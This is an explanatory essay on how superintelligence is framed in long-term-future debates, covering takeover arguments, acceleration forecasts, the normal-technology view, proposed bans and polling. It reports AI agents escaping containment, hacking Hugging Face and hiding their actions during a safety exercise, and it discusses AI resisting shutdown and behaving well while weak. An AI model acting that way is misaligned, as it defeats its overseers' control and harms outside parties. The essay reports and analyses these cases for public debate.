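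## How is superintelligence framed in debates about the long-term future?

People who agree on what superintelligence is can still disagree about what its arrival would be like. Some expect a single decisive event, after which one AI system or its owner controls the future. Others expect many large changes within a few years. A third group thinks AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and a fourth emphasizes that people can decide not to build superintelligence. These positions overlap, since someone who fears a decisive event has a strong reason to want a ban.

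### One decisive event

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers what would happen if one project got far ahead of the others. If takeoff took only weeks, a project with a lead of a few months could have a superintelligence before its rivals reached human level. The project might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The outcome would then depend on the system's goals.

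According to the **orthogonality thesis**, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Making a chess program stronger does not change its goal from winning to playing beautiful games. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand human morality perfectly and still aim to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis does not address which goals are likely.

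**Instrumental convergence** is the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Whether a system is supposed to make paperclips or cure malaria, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources. A system with no hostility to people might therefore stop them from switching it off. Bostrom adds that a system with such a goal has a reason to behave well while it is weak, which would make good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. He recommends working out how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, and cooperating so that rival projects do not skimp on safety.

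Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more certain of disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to develop goals its makers never intended and kill everyone in pursuing them. They want an international treaty that stops work on superintelligence everywhere and limits how many advanced chips anyone may run without monitoring, and they want governments to be willing to destroy data centres that break the rules.

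Critics object that these conclusions come from reasoning about idealised agents. A system like AIXI pursues one fixed goal in every situation and without limit. Today's language models take on different roles depending on their instructions, and usually stop when they finish a task. Instrumental convergence also identifies actions that would be useful to a system, but the system may not take them. For example, most students do not steal exam papers, even though doing so could get them better marks.

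Defenders reply that companies are training AI to complete longer tasks without help, which rewards systems for getting around obstacles. An incident in July 2026 gives this reply some support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it broke their supervisors' instructions. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

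Nobody had told the agents to break into a company, so the attack is a real example of a harmful step that looked useful for an assigned task. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting drive for power. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes a message in which an agent judged its prospects to be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." That conclusion would make sense for an agent that put the group's success first, but it does not fit a simple picture in which every agent protects itself. The attack was also discovered, although OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice it. A takeover would require systems that could win against people trying to stop them.

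### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to bring many hard decisions in quick succession. They argue that AI researchers could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. Human research effort grows by roughly 4% a year, which multiplies it by about 50 over a century.
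2. To fit the same progress into ten years, researchers would have a tenth of the time for each stage, so there would need to be ten times as many of them.
3. By the end of the decade, the world would therefore need about 50 × 10 = 500 times today's research effort.
4. If AI systems began by matching all human researchers and their effort grew 25-fold a year, they would pass that level within two years, since 25 × 25 = 625.

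MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated the 25-fold figure from recent trends. They allow for those trends to slow considerably, but they assume that extra researchers do not hinder one another and that laboratories and factories can keep up with them.

Institutions would not automatically speed up with the technology. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. If events moved ten times as fast, the leaders involved would have had about 31 hours to find a way out. MacAskill and Moorhouse list problems that might arrive at this pace, including:

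- AI systems that escape human control
- new weapons that small groups could build
- governments or companies that use AI to seize power
- competition for resources in space
- digital minds that may deserve moral consideration
- persuasive AI that makes it harder for people to know what is true.

A particular concern in these debates is lock-in, the permanent fixing of values or power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and dictators eventually die. A ruler with loyal AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The systems could also go on enforcing the ruler's wishes for centuries, because software can be copied exactly and moved to new machines. The same methods could make a good constitution last, but a society that fixed its values too early would preserve its mistakes. Slavery, for example, seemed normal to many educated people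 for most of recorded history.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing now because some problems will arrive before a superintelligent adviser that could help solve them. They are answering the objection that preparation is wasted effort, since nobody will need a treaty about asteroids if AI escapes control, and a superintelligent adviser could write a better treaty than people can if AI stays under control. In their view, a group could seize power with AI that is only somewhat better than people, and early decisions about who owns resources in space would be hard to reverse. They therefore recommend that governments make it harder for anyone to seize power and start agreeing rules for space and for digital minds, and that developers build AI tools that help people reason and negotiate. Their reply is convincing for power grabs, where delay could be fatal, but less so for digital minds,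 about which people may know much more in ten years.

In Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues also expect a series of changes. One of them, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization", does not require AI to become more capable. If running costs keep falling as they have, almost anyone could afford work that only the richest companies can pay for today. A small charity might spend a few dollars to have teams of AI agents search for existing drugs that treat a rare disease by proposing and criticising hypotheses. Such work would become a commodity, like electricity, and a customer could switch suppliers without noticing much difference.

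Genewein and colleagues find some degree of this highly plausible even if their figures are wrong by several orders of magnitude. Recent prices support their view. The price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023 by one estimate they cite, and 13-fold by another. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers. The process would be slower if companies used most of the new computing power for research. Tasks that still required people would also become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

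### AI as a normal technology

Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might be no more disruptive than the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this kind of view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI's significance to that of electricity, but expect its largest effects to take decades because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work.

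The last step can be slow, as it was when factories switched from steam to electricity. Early owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect further delays wherever mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

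They also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. Like Chollet, they attribute most of humanity's progress to tools, knowledge and institutions rather than to better brains. If intelligence does not automatically bring power, governments can restrict what AI systems may do even if they cannot limit the systems' intelligence. A bank, for example, could let an AI system recommend transfers, require a person to approve large ones, and monitor the system for unusual activity.

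Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as a guide to policy. They think using the term confuses a system's abilities with its control over events, and leads to comparisons between machines and unaided humans when the people doing the work will have AI tools too. They also argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer measures that help in many possible futures. They recommend building resilience through better computer security, early detection of disease outbreaks and rules for particular uses. They think a ban on powerful models could make society more fragile by leaving the technology in the hands of a few companies.

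The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but an intelligent system can still gain power if people give it control. A company whose rivals let AI make decisions in seconds may feel forced to stop waiting for human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect law and the cost of accidents to discourage this. That has worked in aviation, but it works less well where the company that saves money does not pay for the accident.

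*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that people are already adopting AI faster than the theory predicts. Doctors and lawyers, for example, began using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to buy an approved system. A more important reply is that an AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its newest model for programming. METR's finding that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests that adoption there has been quick. If an intelligence explosion began inside a few companies, slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent it.

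In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean predictable or harmless. Two months later, they wrote an article with several members of the AI Futures Project setting out the two groups' shared beliefs. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became something much stronger, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that people should not yet hand AI control of critical systems. They still disagree mostly about whether strong AGI will come soon. This matters a great deal because good computer security and disease surveillance would help in either case but might be far too little against a superintelligence.

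### Deciding not to build it

All of these views involve forecasts of what AI will do. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement that treats superintelligence as something people can decide whether to build. It calls for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that supporters come from both sides of American politics. They range from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

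An open letter from 2023 asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The newer statement has no time limit. Both conditions must hold before the prohibition ends, so scientific consensus would not be enough if the public still objected. But the statement does not specify who would measure the consensus, or how much support counts as strong. Critics could fairly say that these conditions might never be met, because nobody can prove in advance that a system cleverer than its testers is safe. A supporter could answer that drug companies also have to show a product is safe before selling it, and that being unable to do this for superintelligence is a reason not to build it.

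Politicians in two countries have turned the idea into bills. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced the first on 8 September 2026, according to Miotti. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, as Alina Maria Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

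Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

Sanders's proposed ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This is a higher bar than in Sanders and Casar's summary three weeks earlier, which included systems that only *match* human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

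Even the newer wording does not specify which humans the system must exceed. If they are typical adults, a court might decide that a system of the near future qualifies. If they are the best experts in each field, the standard is close to the one Morris and colleagues set. The second kind of system in the law's definition need not be general, since a program that could only design and release a deadly virus might be able to destroy humanity. Including such a program makes sense in a law meant to prevent disaster, but researchers would not usually call it a superintelligence.

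The pause would apply to systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, and Stan reports that it would begin at once. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also watch for warning signs, such as a system's ability to change its own functions.

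Inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure intelligence, but a fixed number of operations can produce more capable models as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1/27 of the operations, and the pause would not apply. The threshold is also low by current standards. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would cover work on ordinary commercial models as well as attempts to build a superintelligence.

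The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what its sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which they compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which he described as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If "without human input" is a strict condition, the bill would not cover the AI-assisted research that AI companies do now, because people still supervise it.

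Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors invited this objection in their first announcement, which listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to ban, directly after describing how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their restrictions. The announcement of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, is milder. It says the department would supervise the removal of such abilities, and the destruction only of superintelligence itself. A company could then keep a model after correcting it, as long as the model had not crossed the main threshold.

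Several employees of AI companies support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", though he was using "superintelligence" as his new name for AI in general.

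### Slowing down instead

Amodei proposed a milder course on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His proposal has three steps, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026): AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the companies would coordinate on how fast to advance, and countries would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

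The first step is the easiest, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals. The second step, slowing down, needs an agreement between companies, because a company that slowed down alone might fall behind. Unless governments allowed it, such an agreement could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together.

Miotti argues that slowing down would not reduce the risk of extinction, since the companies would still build a superintelligence nobody could control. That claim is too strong, because extra time reduces the danger if researchers use it to learn how to inspect a system's goals, or if governments use it to negotiate. If safety research makes no progress, the extra time does not help and Miotti's conclusion follows. His organisation's draft bill is narrower than the Sanders and Casar bill in one way, because it would prohibit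 superintelligent AI while allowing other AI development to continue.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans surveyed favour caution, although the size of the majority depends on the question. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, about 64% thought that developers should create superhuman AI only after showing it to be safe and controllable, or never create it. Only 5% favoured the present approach of fast development with little regulation.

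The survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the result. But the 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it, and these groups could vote differently on a permanent ban. "Safe and controllable" is also an easy phrase to agree with, and the organisation that published the survey was campaigning for a prohibition.

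In an earlier poll, conducted in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they would rather slow down or speed up AI development. About 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. The question did not mention superintelligence or any downside of delay, such as a later cure for cancer, so the result is poor evidence of support for a ban. Polls also rarely measure how much people care about an issue, and a voter who wants slower AI may still choose a candidate because of taxes or rent.

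### Could a ban work, and what would it cost?

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require detecting violations. Training the largest models requires data centres that are visible to satellites and use as much power as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But inspectors could not tell from outside whether a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden system. They would need access to the machines or monitoring devices on the chips. Hidden projects could also become smaller as algorithms improved, so a ban enforceable in 2027 might not be in 2037.

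The most common political objection to stopping development of superintelligence is rivalry between states. If the United States stopped and China did not, China might gain the decisive advantage that Bostrom described. Sanders and Casar would therefore make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Sanders compares the task with the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Miotti wants the United States and its allies to deter other countries from developing superintelligence.

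The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that rivals can agree when both fear the same disaster. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors to check. But it ended in 2019, and missiles are easier to count than computer programs. It is also unclear whether China's government fears superintelligence enough to accept inspections. If both governments believed Yudkowsky and Soares, neither would want to win the race, but a government that believes its own system will stay under control has much less reason to stop.

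Delay could also mean more deaths. Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread concern about superintelligence, argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that developing it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without it. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, 600 million people, or about 7.5% of the world's eight billion, would die because of a ten-year delay. By this count, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 7.5 percentage points.

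The assumption is extremely optimistic about superintelligence, since trials and manufacturing take time and many deaths have causes that medicine cannot remove. If superintelligence prevented a tenth of the deaths, the required reduction in risk would fall to 0.75 points. The calculation also includes only people who are already alive. Anyone who values future generations has a reason to accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

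### What if everything goes well?

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) leaves these dangers aside and asks what people would do in a world where technology had solved every practical problem. The obvious worry is unemployment, but he thinks people could get used to it, since children and retired people already live without jobs. The deeper worry is that leisure would lose its point too. Many people run to stay healthy, but a pill might keep them just as healthy. Parents read to their children partly to help them learn, but a machine might teach the children better.

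People could still enjoy such a life, and Bostrom thinks that pleasure, beauty and rich experience would count for a lot. They could also choose purposes for themselves, like a climber who refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Some purposes would remain even without artificial rules. For instance, someone who has promised to do something personally can't keep that promise by having a machine do it.

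The book is a thought experiment and offers no evidence that such a future is likely. It is relevant to the debate about a ban because how much people value a possible future affects how much risk they will accept to reach it. Someone who finds Bostrom's utopia empty loses less by waiting than someone who sees it as the best thing that could ever happen.

### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

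Another group of critics thinks this attention is misplaced. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the social effects of AI, replied that hypothetical risks distract from harm companies are causing now. They listed worker exploitation, the use of people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic images and text, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also argued that talk of all-powerful machines makes the products seem more impressive and hides who is responsible for them.

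Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 participants, they showed some participants news headlines about AI catastrophe and compared their later answers with those of other participants. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

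The experiments measured ordinary people's opinions shortly after they read a headline, so they could not show how lawmakers divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited money. The evidence on those questions is mixed. Sen. Bernie Sanders has worked on both subjects. His office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to stop the construction of new data centres, quotes the call to prohibit superintelligence in its findings. Public concern about a present harm has also grown while superintelligence has been in the news. The Los Angeles Times reports an AP-NORC poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

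Some measures address both the current harms of AI and the risks of superintelligence. Outside auditors could look for discrimination in lending as well as signs that a model evades its instructions, and liability rules for AI systems would apply to both small and large accidents. Other measures compete for funding. A government that can fund only one new laboratory must choose between studying chatbots' effects on teenagers and studying how to control superhuman systems, and its choice depends partly on how soon it expects such systems.

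### Facts, definitions and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Others would remain even if everyone knew exactly what AI was going to do.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can one project get far enough ahead to dominate the rest? | Facts | Measurements of research speed at several companies |
| Do capable AI systems seek power when nobody asks them to? | Facts | Tests of many models, and full records of incidents |
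| How quickly will hospitals, courts and factories change because of AI? | Facts | Figures on use, output and accidents |
| Could inspectors find a secret project? | Facts | Trial inspections of real data centres |
| Must a superintelligence beat typical people, or the best experts? | Definitions | A law or forecast that names the comparison |
| Does a system that is dangerous in only one field count? | Definitions | Separate terms for danger and general ability |
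| Can a technology as important as electricity be "normal"? | Definitions | A stated limit on speed or size of effect |
| How much risk of extinction is worth taking to cure disease sooner? | Values | Facts about the risk help, but people must still weigh it |
| Do future generations count as much as people alive now? | Values | Moral argument |
| Who should decide whether to build superintelligence? | Values | A political process that the losing side accepts |
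| Should present harms come before possible catastrophes? | Values, and facts about how likely and how near the catastrophes are | Better forecasts, and open decisions about budgets |
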